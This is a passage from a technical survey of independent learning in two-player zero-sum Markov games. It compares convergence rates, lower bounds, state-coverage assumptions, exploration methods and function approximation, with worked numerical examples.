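Self-play, in which one designer runs both learners, often relaxes these conditions. In Cen and colleagues' method, the players share the entropies of their policies. In Ma's, they share their whole policies, and in Alacaoglu and colleagues', they agree on stages beforehand. Real competitors have no reason to do any of this, but a complete ban on communication is hard to state mathematically. *The Harder Path* points out that a player's actions affect the opponent's payoffs, so the player could pass information through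 those payoffs.

A rational learner approaches a best response to any opponent whose policy converges, including one whose policy is fixed. Suppose the minimiser in the example game converges to always picking H. The maximiser's equilibrium policy still earns 0.764, but a rational maximiser learns to always pick H too and earns 2. But if the minimiser later switched to T, the maximiser would earn nothing until it adapted.

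### Convergence without a rate

In the method of Sayin and colleagues, each player keeps an estimate q(s,a) of its marginalised Q-values and an estimate v(s) of the value of each state. It has no separate actor: its policy x is the softmax of q/τ. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and moving to s′, the player computes

q(s,a) ← q(s,a) + (α/x(a|s))·[r + γ·v(s′) − q(s,a)],
v(s) ← v(s) + β·[Σ x(a|s)·q(s,a) − v(s)].

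Dividing α by the action's probability makes up for rare play. If the player picks an action one time in ten, the steps for its estimate are ten times as large, so the estimates for all actions move at the same average speed. The ratio β/α tends to zero, so the local payoff tables change slowly compared with the policies. Because the players keep separate value estimates, their two copies of a local table need not sum to zero during learning, and part of the proof shows that this mismatch vanishes.

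The strongest version of the theorem requires every state to have a positive chance of being reached from every other within a fixed number of rounds, whatever actions the players take. If the temperature also falls to zero slowly enough, the value estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. Under the weaker condition that some sequence of actions connects every pair of states, the temperature must stay above a positive floor, and an error proportional to that floor remains.

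The theorem gives no convergence rate. It covers a weighted average of past policies, and Cai and colleagues note that the policies actually played may still cycle. The temperature can also fall no faster than one over the logarithm of the number of visits. Sayin and colleagues simulated a game with five states, three actions and γ = 0.6, starting at a temperature of 0.07. Under their schedule, halving that temperature takes about 10⁹⁸ visits to a state. The value estimates settled at the equilibrium values, but the temperature was effectively fixed.

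*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (February 2026) gives a guarantee for the policies played by using the average itself as the policy. A fast critic updates q as above. The actor then moves the policy a small step towards the action with the highest q, mixed with a share ε of uniformly random play, so the policy is a running average of past best responses. A slow critic updates v. After k updates, the step sizes of the fast critic, actor and slow critic are k^(−ρ), k^(−σ) and 1/k, with 1/2 < ρ < σ < 1. For ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, they are about 0.00025, 0.000016 and 0.000001 after a million updates.

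With probability 1, neither player can eventually gain more than 2ε·R/(1 − γ)² by deviating, where R is the largest reward in absolute value. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.08 for γ = 0.5. For γ = 0.99 it is 200, which is twice the largest possible payoff and therefore uninformative. The theorem again gives no convergence rate, and it requires a positive probability of moving from any state to any other in a single round, whatever the players do. The example game does not meet this condition, since play never ends after a mismatch. The same updates also converge in games where all players share one reward, so a player need not know whether the game is zero-sum or shared-reward.

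### Final policies from a planned number of samples

Wei and colleagues obtained a convergence rate for a version of their optimistic gradient method that learns from samples. It estimates each step from a batch of play in which the policies stay fixed, apart from a little random exploration. If exploration makes up a share δ of play, a player may choose some actions with probability only proportional to δ. Estimating the payoffs of those actions to within δ takes about 1/δ² observations of each, so a batch contains about 1/δ³ transitions.

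Reducing the mean squared distance from equilibrium to ξ takes about 1/ξ steps with an estimation error of order ξ, which requires about 1/ξ⁴ transitions in total. The duality gap is at most proportional to the distance, which is then about √ξ, so a gap of ε takes about 1/ε⁸ transitions. The gap after t transitions is of order t^(−1/8). The constants depend on the game through the factor C from the exact-value analysis.

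This method is uncoupled in what each player observes, but the players have to start and end their batches together. To choose the batch length, they also need to know in advance how long play can take to reach any state.

In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had each player move its policy gradually towards a softmax response to its estimated Q-values, instead of holding the policy fixed for a batch of samples. The state values stay fixed during this inner loop, and an outer loop then updates them. They proved a bound of about 1/ε² samples, but only up to a bias from the softmax.

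Lowering the temperature τ to remove the bias makes the number of samples grow very rapidly. With two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, each action's probability is guaranteed only to be at least 1/(e^(2/τ) + 1), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for τ = 0.1. The matrix-game theorem in the later paper *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) then requires the policy's step size to be at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁹ times the critic's. The paper adds explicit random exploration, which brings the total number of samples to about 1/ε⁸.

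Both t^(−1/8) rates hold for the final policies of a run whose length the players fix beforehand. Wei and colleagues bound the gap with high probability for every starting state, while Chen and colleagues bound its expected value for a given distribution of starting states. Both results need the hitting-time assumption that, under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to reach any state from any other is at most some finite L. Chen and colleagues also assume that no pair of deterministic policies makes play visit the states in a fixed rotation.

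### A guarantee at every round

The 2023 method by Cai and colleagues needs no batches and no knowledge of L, and its bound holds for all rounds simultaneously. In each state, a player estimates the loss of the action it picked by dividing the observed loss by the action's probability plus a small offset. The offset biases the estimate slightly but keeps it from becoming enormous when the action was unlikely. The player then takes an entropy-regularised multiplicative weights step, while a slow critic averages the observed r + γv(s′).

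The critic leaves out the entropy terms, so the players do not need to exchange entropies. This settles the question Cen and colleagues left open.

For matrix games, the method reaches a gap of order t^(−1/8) with high probability, the first such rate from bandit feedback. After 10⁸ rounds, its temperature is 0.1, its offset 0.001 and its policy step size 0.00001. In Markov games, the local table also changes between visits to a state, so the critic must update even more slowly. Its learning rate cannot fall faster than one over the number of visits, because the steps would then have a finite sum and the estimate could stop short of the right value. With all four schedules chosen to respect this limit, the gap is of order t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any ν > 0. A smaller ν improves this rate but increases the factor L^(2+1/ν) in the bound, which is 10¹² for L = 10 and ν = 0.1.

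A third algorithm by the same authors drops the hitting-time assumption but has a weaker guarantee, path convergence. The average duality gap over the states visited during play falls as t^(−1/10), with each gap measured in the matrix game built from the true equilibrium values. The policies may stay bad indefinitely in states that play rarely reaches, and a player who steered the game there could exploit them. The bound is also very large. For γ = 0.5, one state and two actions, it limits the number of rounds with a gap above 0.1 only to the order of 5 × 10¹⁴ times the twentieth power of a logarithm.

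### Splitting the critic in two

In October 2026, Zhang improved the rate to t^(−1/4) at every round, under the same hitting-time assumption and with the same feedback. In the earlier method, a single value estimate both averages out noise and defines the matrix games that the policies learn. Averaging works best when the estimate can change quickly, but the policies need games that stay nearly fixed. Zhang's method, Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), therefore keeps a fast average z(s) and a slow value w(s). Scaling payoffs by 1 − γ keeps both between 0 and 1.

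The slow values define a payoff table in each state:

M_s(a,b) = (1 − γ)·r(s,a,b) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a,b)·w(s′).

At the equilibrium of the example game, w is 0.382 in the live state, and the table has 0.691 for a match on H, 0.5 for a match on T and 0.191 for a mismatch. The method reduces the two errors in Zhang's bound from the first section, the largest local duality gap and the Bellman residual. The residual is the largest difference between w(s) and the value of the table in s. It matters because policies can have a local gap of zero even when the tables are wrong. If w = 0 in the example and both players pick H half the time, the local gap is zero but the true gap is 0.333. The residual is then 0.25, and the bound is 8 times that, or 2.

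After each transition, a player computes the target Y = (1 − γ)r + γw(s′), whose average is the table entry for the actions taken. The player subtracts w(s), which reduces the noise without changing the differences between actions, then divides by g = 1 − γ + γ(max w − min w) + τ, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. The maximiser reverses the sign so that both players minimise a loss ℓ. The estimated loss is ℓ/p for the chosen action, where p is the probability of choosing it, and zero for the others.

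**Updating the policy.** The update replaces entropy with the log barrier, −Σ log p(i), the same penalty as in the earlier matrix-game method for bandit feedback. Setting the derivative of its objective to zero gives a rule for the reciprocals of the probabilities:

1/p_new(i) = [1 + αℓ if i was picked, otherwise 1] / [(1 + αθ)·p(i)] + λ.

Here α is the step size, θ = τ/g is the regularisation strength, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A floor h keeps every action in use. The log barrier prevents one unlucky sample from reducing a rare action's probability to almost zero. If a player picks an action with probability 0.01 and suffers a loss of 1, the estimated loss is 100. With a step size of 0.1 and no regularisation, multiplicative weights would cut the action's probability by a factor of about 22,000. The log barrier raises the reciprocal of the probability from 100 to about 110,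 so the probability falls only to 0.0091.

The player also moves z(s) a fraction κ of the way towards the target Y, so z(s) is a running average of the targets. As the policies come to solve the local table, the average of Y approaches the table's value, which w(s) should equal.

**Correcting the values.** The player changes w and τ only when every state has supplied at least one transition since the last change, so every policy gets at least one update on the current tables. Zhang calls this period a cover. At the end of each cover, the player adds β·(z(s) − w(s)) to each w(s), with the difference clipped to lie between −τ and τ, so no value moves by more than βτ.

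**Lowering the temperature.** At the same time, τ shrinks by the fraction

β/[2(1/(1 − γ) + √(A + B))] · τ/max(τ, D),

where D is the largest difference between z and w. If the values lag far behind their targets, D is large and the temperature falls more slowly.

Once θ is small, κ is proportional to θ², α to θ³ and β to θ⁴. At θ = 0.01, each is at least 100 times smaller than the one before, so the fast average tracks the policies and the policies track the slow values. The actor-dual-critic dynamics use the same order of speeds. The exponent in Zhang's rate follows from β. If each cover lowers τ by a fraction proportional to τ⁴, reaching a given τ takes on the order of 1/τ⁴ covers. Each cover lasts on the order of L + 1 rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and the gap is proportional to τ, so the gap after t rounds is of order t^(−1/4).

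The full bound, up to logarithms, is

Gap(x_t, y_t) ≤ constant × (A + B)·(L + 1)^(1/4) / [(1 − γ)^(9/4)·(t + 1)^(1/4)].

The result holds with high probability for all rounds and all starting states at once. The players need to know the sets of states, the number of actions on each side and the discount factor, but not L, the length of the run or the confidence level. They rely on the game being zero-sum, because the minimiser recovers the reward r by reversing the sign of its own payoff. Zhang separately proves that the method is rational against any opponent whose policy converges, whatever rule that opponent follows.

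### The rates in numbers of samples

The table below gives the number of transitions needed to reach a gap of 0.1, calculated from only the exponent of each rate. The first four rows assume a bound on hitting times.

| Method | Published | Which policies | Transitions for a gap of 0.1 | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, sampled | 2021 | Final | 10⁸ | Agreed batches and a known bound L |
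| Cai and colleagues | 2023 | Every round | About 10⁹ | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024 | Final, in expectation | 10⁸ | No fixed rotation of states |
| Zhang | 2026 | Every round | 10⁴ | Both players know the game is zero-sum |
| Sayin and colleagues | 2021 | Weighted average | No rate | Every state reachable whatever the players do |
| *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* | 2026 | Those played, near equilibrium | No rate | Every transition possible |

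The remaining factors are large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zhang's bound gives about 1.3 × 10⁹·(L + 1) rounds for a gap of 0.1 with two actions per player and γ = 0.5. With ten actions per player and γ = 0.9, payoffs can reach 10, and the bound gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴·(L + 1) rounds for a gap of 1.

The method is also slow at first because the temperature starts at 512(1 − γ), or 256 for γ = 0.5, which keeps the policies close to uniform for a long time. The proof requires the constant c in the step sizes to be sufficiently small but doesn't give a value. Even at c = 0.1, with two actions per player, the temperature would take more than 50,000 covers to fall to 1. Zhang reports no experiments, so the method's performance on a real game is unknown.

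### Why a quarter is the limit

A matrix game is a Markov game with one state and no future payoffs, so any limit on learning in matrix games also applies to Markov games. *The Harder Path* proves such a limit with a family of two-by-two games. The minimiser picks a row and loses 1 with the probability shown, where e is a small number whose sign neither player knows.

| | maximiser's first action | maximiser's second action |
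|---|---|---|
| minimiser's first action | 2/3 − e | 1/3 + e |
| minimiser's second action | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The maximiser's equilibrium policy is one half on each action, whatever e is. The minimiser's depends on the sign of e. It picks the first action with probability 0.588 for e = 0.05 and 0.435 for e = −0.05. To learn the sign, the minimiser has to detect a difference in its own payoffs. If the maximiser picks its first action with probability 1/2 + d, the minimiser's first action has an expected loss of 1/2 + d/3 − 2de. This loss differs between the two possible games by 4d|e|, which is zero when the maximiser plays its equilibrium policy exactly.

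So the better the maximiser plays, the less the minimiser can learn. With |e| = 0.05, the difference is 0.1 if the maximiser always picks its first action, but 0.01 if d = 0.05. The smaller difference takes about 100 times as many rounds to detect.

If both players must have a gap of at most g at every round, then d can be at most of order g, and the minimiser has to detect values of e of order g. The difference in payoffs is of order g², which takes about 1/g⁴ rounds to detect. The gap after t rounds therefore cannot shrink faster than t^(−1/4).

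The exact theorem is that no method achieves a root mean square gap of t^(−1/4)/236 on all these games when neither player sees the other's actions. A player who sees them can estimate the entire payoff table, which allows a rate of t^(−1/2).

If only the expected gap matters, the limit is t^(−1/3). The maximiser can then play far from equilibrium in a small share g of rounds. Payoffs in those rounds differ by order g, so detection takes about 1/g³ rounds in total. *The Harder Path* also gives a method that attains both limits, up to logarithms. Both players run a standard bandit algorithm in a shrinking share of rounds and play its average policy in the rest. With a share of t^(−1/2), the algorithm has run about √t times after t rounds, so its average has a gap of order t^(−1/4). The players are not fully uncoupled, because they need a shared random number to explore in the same rounds.

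*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (April 2026) removes this requirement and obtains a convergence rate of t^(−1/4) at every round with high probability. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) obtains the same exponent when players choose from general convex sets instead of finite sets of actions.

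Zhang's exponent is therefore the best possible for high-probability guarantees of this kind, and further work can improve only the dependence on the numbers of actions, L and the horizon. For the expected gap in Markov games, a rate between t^(−1/4) and t^(−1/3) remains possible. The 2025 averaging method of Cai and colleagues does not avoid the limit. It recovers the latest payoffs by multiplying observed ones by t. With bandit feedback, this would also multiply the sampling error by t, so they had to add a separate estimation step.

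### Opponents that never settle

Rationality gives no guarantee against an opponent that keeps changing its policy. In a matrix game, multiplicative weights still does nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. Wei and colleagues cite Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) for a proof that achieving this in Markov games is computationally hard. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that it also takes too many samples if the opponent's actions are hidden.

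A small game with 30 rounds shows why. The maximiser earns 1 at the end if its 30 actions match a fixed secret code, and 0 otherwise. The state is one bit that records whether its actions have matched the code so far. Before every game, the minimiser privately draws a random key for each round and reverses the bit's meaning in rounds where the key is 1. It can do this with four actions, one for each rule that turns the maximiser's action into the next bit.

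The maximiser then sees only random bits, whatever it does, and learns nothing until the final payoff. It has to try codes one at a time, which takes about 540 million games on average, while a fixed policy that plays the code earns 1 in every game. If the maximiser could see the minimiser's actions, it would find the code after at most 30 failures, because the minimiser's choice of rule reveals whether the code entered so far is correct. However, *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves that in general the problem remains hard even when the opponent's actions are visible, unless the opponent's policies also become known after each game.

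A learner can still aim for the value of the game instead of the best policy in hindsight. Cai and colleagues note that against any opponent, their third algorithm's average payoff is eventually at most slightly below the game's value, a guarantee it inherits from an earlier method. This guarantee is weak in the secret-code game, because a minimiser trying to win could hold the payoff to zero.

### Games that are not zero-sum

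If the players' rewards are not opposed, even two cooperative learners face a computational barrier. Two uncoupled learners that find an equilibrium can be simulated on one computer, so they cannot be fast where no fast algorithm exists. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in discounted games with general rewards, even for constant accuracy and only two players who take turns. The result also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker notion in which a shared random signal may coordinate the players. A linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in any matrix game, so the difficulty comes from requiring one stationary policy to work across all states.

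## Visiting every state and approximating the policy

Learners who estimate payoffs from play need data from every state where a mistake would lower their payoff. Most policy-gradient theorems for games assume that the starting states or the game's own dynamics supply these data, rather than making the players gather them. These assumptions differ widely in what they rule out. Most theorems also assume a table with one row per state, which is impossible in a large game.

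### What the theorems assume about coverage

The mildest condition is a bound on the distribution mismatch. Let ρ be the distribution of starting states and d(s) the discounted share of play spent in state s. For a single learner, the mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio d(s)/ρ(s) over all states when the learner follows its best policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that choosing ρ to keep this ratio small requires some knowledge of the best policy.

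In a game, the best policy depends on the opponent. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore use the minimax mismatch coefficient:

C = max over the opponent's policies of [ min over best responses of ( max over s of d(s)/ρ(s) ) ].

They compute this for each player and take the larger value. If a best response spends 5 per cent of play in a state where 0.1 per cent of games start, the ratio there is 50. If no games start there, the ratio is infinite. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) uses a stricter version that takes the largest ratio over all policies, not just best responses.

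Concentrability is stricter still, because the players may change policies every round. Let σ be the distribution from which the learner draws its training states, and let P₁, …, P_j be the transition matrices under j arbitrary pairs of policies. Then

c(j) = sup over all j pairs of [ max over s of (ρP₁P₂…P_j)(s)/σ(s) ].

The numerator is the probability of being in s after j rounds. Zhao and colleagues combine these numbers into weighted averages, such as

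C′ = (1 − γ)² · Σ m·γ^(m−1)·c(m−1), summing over m ≥ 1.

The weights sum to 1, so a bound on every c(j) also bounds C′.

Bounded concentrability implies bounded mismatch when σ = ρ, because d is a weighted average of the distributions in the numerator. The converse fails, as Daskalakis and colleagues prove with a five-state game. A simpler game with two states shows why. In the first state, each player settles or gambles. The maximiser gets 0.5 if both settle, 1 if only it settles and 0 if only the minimiser settles, and the game ends in all three cases. If both gamble, play moves to the second state, where the maximiser gets something between 0 and 1. Each player's best response is always to settle, so no best response leads to the second state. If every game starts in the first state, the mismatch coefficient is therefore 1. Concentrability is infinite, because the players reach the second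 state if both gamble, but no game starts there.

The hitting-time assumption, which Zhang shares with several earlier results, implies bounded concentrability. If expected hitting times are at most L under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to return to a state is at most L + 1, so any fixed pair of policies spends at least a fraction 1/(L + 1) of its rounds in each state. If σ consists of these long-run frequencies, no c(j) can exceed L + 1. The players can also draw states from σ without resets, by continuing to play. However, L must be at least S − 1, because the S frequencies are each at least 1/(L + 1) and sum to 1.

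*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* uses an even stronger condition, that every transition is possible whatever the players do. If every transition has probability at least p, then L is at most 1/p.

The example game violates the hitting-time assumption because play never leaves the end state. Restarting the game whenever it ends would not help, since a pair that always picks H never reaches the end state. Concentrability is not a problem in this game, because no c(j) exceeds 2 when σ is split evenly between the live state and the end state.

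A minimum stopping probability ζ limits how long play lasts but doesn't determine which states it reaches. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither this condition nor bounded concentrability implies the other. A game that never stops has concentrability of at most S if σ is uniform. A game that always starts in the same state and stops with probability 1/2 in every round has infinite concentrability if σ is that starting distribution. Zhao and colleagues consider a minimum stopping probability nonstandard and hard to check empirically, but for a discounted game, a simulator can create one by ending play with probability 1 − γ after every round.

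The last condition is a lower bound on every action probability. Alacaoglu and colleagues assume one for their faster rate, while other methods enforce it. In the method of Daskalakis and colleagues, the slow player takes random actions with probability of order ε and the fast player with probability of order ε². The bound guarantees data about every action in the states the players visit, but it does little to make them visit new states.

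### A corridor

Suppose a corridor of ten states leads to a far room, and each player has two actions. In each state, one of the four joint actions moves play forward, and the other three send it back to the first state. From the far room, play returns to the first state. If both players choose actions uniformly at random, the chance of ten correct joint actions in a row is 4⁻¹⁰, about one in a million, and reaching the far room takes about 1.4 million rounds on average. If the players have A and B actions and the corridor has n states, the chance is (AB)⁻ⁿ.

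If σ comes from uniform play, c(10) is about 1.4 million too. If games start in a uniformly random state and σ is also uniform over states, no c(j) exceeds 11. Restarting play in states that players would rarely reach makes the constant small.

Random actions help little. Suppose both players choose uniformly at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise choose the wrong action. Each then picks the right action with probability 0.05. A forward move requires both to pick it, so the probability of ten forward moves in a row is about 10⁻²⁶.

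| Condition | Example game | Corridor, starting in the first state | Corridor, starting in a random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax mismatch | 1 | Infinite | At most 11 |
| Concentrability, σ = ρ | 1 | Infinite | At most 11 |
| Stopping probability | 0.5 | 1 − γ | 1 − γ |
| Hitting time L | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The example's mismatch and concentrability exclude the end state, where the players have no decisions left to make. The corridor's L is infinite because a pair that always picks a wrong joint action never moves forward. If the environment moved the players to a random state in one round out of a hundred, L would be at most 1,100.

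These constants can also exaggerate the difficulty. If the far room rewards the maximiser, the minimiser can refuse to move forward, so the value of the game is zero and neither player needs to know what the room contains. Even if the minimiser plays uniformly, a perfect maximiser gets through only once in 1,024 attempts. The difficulty is real if the maximiser's action alone decides whether play moves forward. Uniform play then takes about 2,000 rounds to reach the far room in a corridor of ten states, and about two billion in a corridor of thirty.

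### Exploring on purpose

Systematic search is much faster than random play. If one try reveals what a joint action does, two cooperating players get through the ten-state corridor after at most 30 failures, because each state has three wrong joint actions.

Optimistic self-play turns this idea into an algorithm. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, keep an upper and a lower estimate of Q for every state and joint action. A bonus widens the gap between the two estimates and shrinks as data accumulate. The algorithm picks both players' actions from a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the maximiser uses the upper estimates and the minimiser uses the lower ones. An untried joint action has a high upper estimate and a low lower one, which encourages both players to try it.

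Feng and colleagues' method needs about H³SAB/ε² episodes for a horizon of H rounds, which matches the best model-based methods. It reduces the data needed by splitting the value of the next state into a fixed reference, estimated from all past samples, and a small correction, estimated from recent ones. For a single learner, the latest upper estimate is the natural reference because it never rises. It can rise in a game, so they use the pair of upper and lower estimates with the smallest difference so far.

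None of these bounds contains a mismatch or concentrability coefficient, but the algorithm controls both players and observes both actions, which independent learners cannot do.

V-learning (2020) explores without this central control. In each state, a player runs a bandit algorithm over its own actions and adds a bonus to its estimate of the state's value. Daskalakis and colleagues note that V-learning satisfies their independence requirement and that its bound has no mismatch coefficient. Its drawback is that the policies it returns depend on the history of play, not only on the current state.

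### The cost of many joint actions

Estimating Q for every joint action requires data for A × B entries per state. Marginalised Q-values have only A + B entries per state, but they change whenever the opponent's policy does, so samples collected in advance are not enough.

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, solve this by sampling adaptively from a simulator. They work backwards from the last round, and at each round of the game they repeat three steps about H³/ε² times:

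1. For every state and each of its own actions, a player draws one transition, with the opponent's action sampled from the opponent's current policy.
2. The player adds the result to a weighted average of past samples, which estimates its marginalised Q-values.
3. The player sets its policy to a softmax of these estimates.

The third step has the same form as the tabular natural policy gradient. At the end, each player takes a weighted average of its policies in every state and adds a bonus based on the variance of the samples to its value estimate. Each repetition uses S(A + B) draws instead of SAB. The total number of draws over H rounds is of order H⁴S(A + B)/ε², and the lower bound is H⁴S·max(A,B)/ε².

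The table gives the orders for 100 states, 100 actions per player, H = 10 and ε = 1, where payoffs can reach 10. The optimistic model-based entry is a 2021 result by Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Source of data | Samples | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, model-based | Play | H⁴SAB/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Feng and colleagues | Play | H⁴SAB/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| V-learning | Play | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
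| Li and colleagues | Simulator | H⁴S(A + B)/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Lower bound | Simulator | H⁴S·max(A,B)/ε² | 10⁸ |

V-learning's bound avoids the product A × B but has an extra factor of H², so even with 100 actions per player it is twice the model-based bound. In discounted games, model-based planning with a simulator needs on the order of SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, which is 10⁹ for γ = 0.9 with the other values unchanged. The discounted bound has one fewer factor of the horizon because the transition probabilities are the same in every round.

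A bound that contains A + B can be larger than one that contains A × B. Zhang's gap is proportional to (A + B)/t^(1/4), so the number of transitions needed to reach a given gap grows with (A + B)⁴. With 100 actions per player, (A + B)⁴ is 1.6 billion, while A × B is 10,000. But Zhang's players have no simulator and never see each other's actions.

### Policy gradients that explore

Policy-gradient methods can also use exploration bonuses. *MADE* (2021) tested this with a single learner on a chain where only the far end gives a reward. It compared the plain policy gradient with versions that add an entropy bonus and one that rewards visits to little-explored regions. Rewarding these visits quickly led to a globally optimal policy and appeared to work better than the entropy bonuses. Entropy bonuses make actions more random, but random actions on a chain mostly lead back to the start.

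For two players, *Provably Efficient Fictitious Play Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) adds separate bonuses for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities change the predicted future payoff by at most H times the sum of their absolute values. The transition bonus is at least this large, so the method's estimates are optimistic with high probability. The analysis covers only games whose transitions have a special structure.

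*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) instead derives coverage from an explorer policy. If the players use the explorer with probability at least q in every episode, regardless of what happened in earlier episodes, and the explorer reaches a required set of states with probability at least ρ, then every episode reaches the set with probability at least qρ. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, this lower bound is 2 per cent, so 100 visits take at most 5,000 episodes on average. This replaces an assumption about every pair of policies with the assumption that one such explorer exists.

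Deliberate exploration by independent learners in general games does not yet have a guarantee for the policies actually played. The last-iterate rates for Markov games in the previous section all rely on bounded hitting times, so they assume that play reaches every state without deliberate exploration. In 2021, Daskalakis and colleagues suggested adding optimism to independent policy gradients, following a single-agent result.

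### Log-linear policies

With too many states for a table, a learner can describe each state and action by a vector φ(s,a) of d features and use the log-linear policy

x(a|s) ∝ exp(θ·φ(s,a)).

The player then learns d numbers, regardless of how many states there are. Zhao and colleagues gave the first sample bound for this kind of policy optimisation in zero-sum Markov games. Their method follows the two-stage scheme and uses natural gradients in both stages.

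In the greedy step, each player fits a vector w to samples by Kakade's least-squares method, so that w·∇log x(a|s) approximates the advantage of each action. The player then adds a multiple of w to its parameters. After T′ updates, the maximiser keeps the average of its policies.

In the iteration step, the method runs T natural gradient updates on the minimiser's policy against a fixed maximiser's policy, using N samples for each update. It then picks one of the minimiser's T policies at random. The pair of policies represents the value function in place of a stored table, and the method estimates a payoff by playing that pair from the relevant state. The players must be able to restart play from a fixed distribution and stop at will, which is less than a full simulator provides.

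Up to constants and logarithms, the iteration step contributes an error of

√(log A/T) + (A/(1 − γ)²)·√C′·(N^(−1/4) + √ε_approx),

where the constants include bounds on the size of the features and of the updates. The greedy step contributes a similar error, under the extra condition that all action probabilities stay above a positive floor. The final bound on the maximiser's exploitability multiplies both errors by a concentrability coefficient and by 1/(1 − γ)², and adds a term that shrinks as γᴷ over K rounds of the scheme.

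An error of ε requires T of order 1/ε² and N of order 1/ε⁴, so the number of samples is of order 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants, that is 100 updates with 10,000 samples each, or a million samples, compared with about 3 × 10¹² for the 1/ε^12.5 bound of Daskalakis and colleagues. Their bound is for the tabular setting, which is easier than function approximation, but their method does not need the players to agree on stages.

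The approximation error ε_approx is the smallest mean squared error that any w can achieve in fitting the advantages, and more data does not reduce it. With γ = 0.9, two actions and all coefficients equal to 1, the bound multiplies √ε_approx by 20,000. A root-mean-square fitting error of 0.01 therefore contributes 200 to the bound, although payoffs cannot exceed 10. Limiting the contribution to 0.1 requires a fitting error of at most 0.000005. The loss may be much smaller in practice, but the theorem is informative only when the features can fit the advantages almost perfectly.

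The number of states also does not appear in the bound, but concentrability can be as large as that number. Zhao and colleagues argue that this dependence is unavoidable in general, because a hard example for a single learner is also a special case of a two-player game. In the single-learner case, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a finer bound, in which the sampling error depends on how well the starting distribution covers the directions of feature space. A suitable distribution makes this coverage constant polynomial in d. Only the approximation error depends on the mismatch, whereas concentrability multiplies both errors in the two-player bound.

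### Equilibrium within a restricted class

If the policies cannot represent the equilibrium, it is no longer clear what the players should converge to. Suppose two one-shot games are equally likely, and in each one both players pick H or T. A mismatch gives a reward of 0 in both games. In the first, any match gives 1. In the second, a match on H gives 1 and a match on T gives 0.5. In equilibrium, both players pick H with probability 0.5 in the first game and 0.333 in the second, and the average value is 0.417.

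If both games have the same features, each player has to use the same probability of picking H in both. The players then face the average of the two tables, and in its equilibrium both pick H with probability 0.429. Neither can gain by switching to another policy of the same kind, so the duality gap within the class is zero. But a minimiser who can tell the games apart holds this maximiser to 0.357, and a maximiser who can do so earns 0.5 against this minimiser, so the true gap is 0.5 − 0.357 = 0.143.

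In *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence*, Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023) define an equilibrium within a class more strictly, as a pair of policies where neither player can gain from any starting state by switching to another policy in the class. No such pair exists in the example above because the two games require different probabilities. The paper's convergence results for features therefore cover only simple settings.

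Their main concern is the parameters. Many parameter vectors give the same softmax policy, so a policy can converge while its parameters diverge to infinity. They prove that this can happen with the entropy-regularised natural gradient, even for a single learner. Each update adds the same term to every action's parameter, which doesn't affect the policy but can keep shifting the parameters. With payoffs of −2 and −3 and a temperature of 1, the best regularised policy picks the first action with probability 0.731. If parameters are clipped to the range from −80 to 80, both eventually reach the same limit, and the policy picks each action with probability one half.

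Dropping the common term solves the problem. For a matrix game in which the maximiser has payoffs My, the update is then

θ_new = (1 − ητ)θ + η·My,

which is the regularised multiplicative weights update from earlier sections, written for parameters instead of probabilities. The parameters converge geometrically to My_τ/τ, where y_τ is the minimiser's policy in the quantal response equilibrium, and an optimistic version allows larger steps. For tabular Markov games, Pattathil and colleagues solve the regularised matrix games in an inner loop and update the Q-values in an outer loop. With exact values, they need on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε) updates in total.

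### Linear critics

Function approximation can also make the critic unstable. Temporal-difference learning uses its own estimates as targets, and if the data also come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, even a critic that is linear in its features can diverge. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, stabilise the critic with a target network, a frozen copy of the parameters that supplies the targets and changes only in an outer loop. In the inner loop, each player fits parameters w to its marginalised Q-values by stochastic gradient steps. It computes its policy from a second set of parameters θ, which follows slowly:

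θ ← (1 − β)θ + βw.

For linear features, and under further assumptions, they prove a bound on the duality gap of the last policies. It was the first such bound for learners who see only their own payoffs and use function approximation, and it requires a polynomial number of samples. The method has no separate actor or policy gradient, although its slow update plays a similar role.

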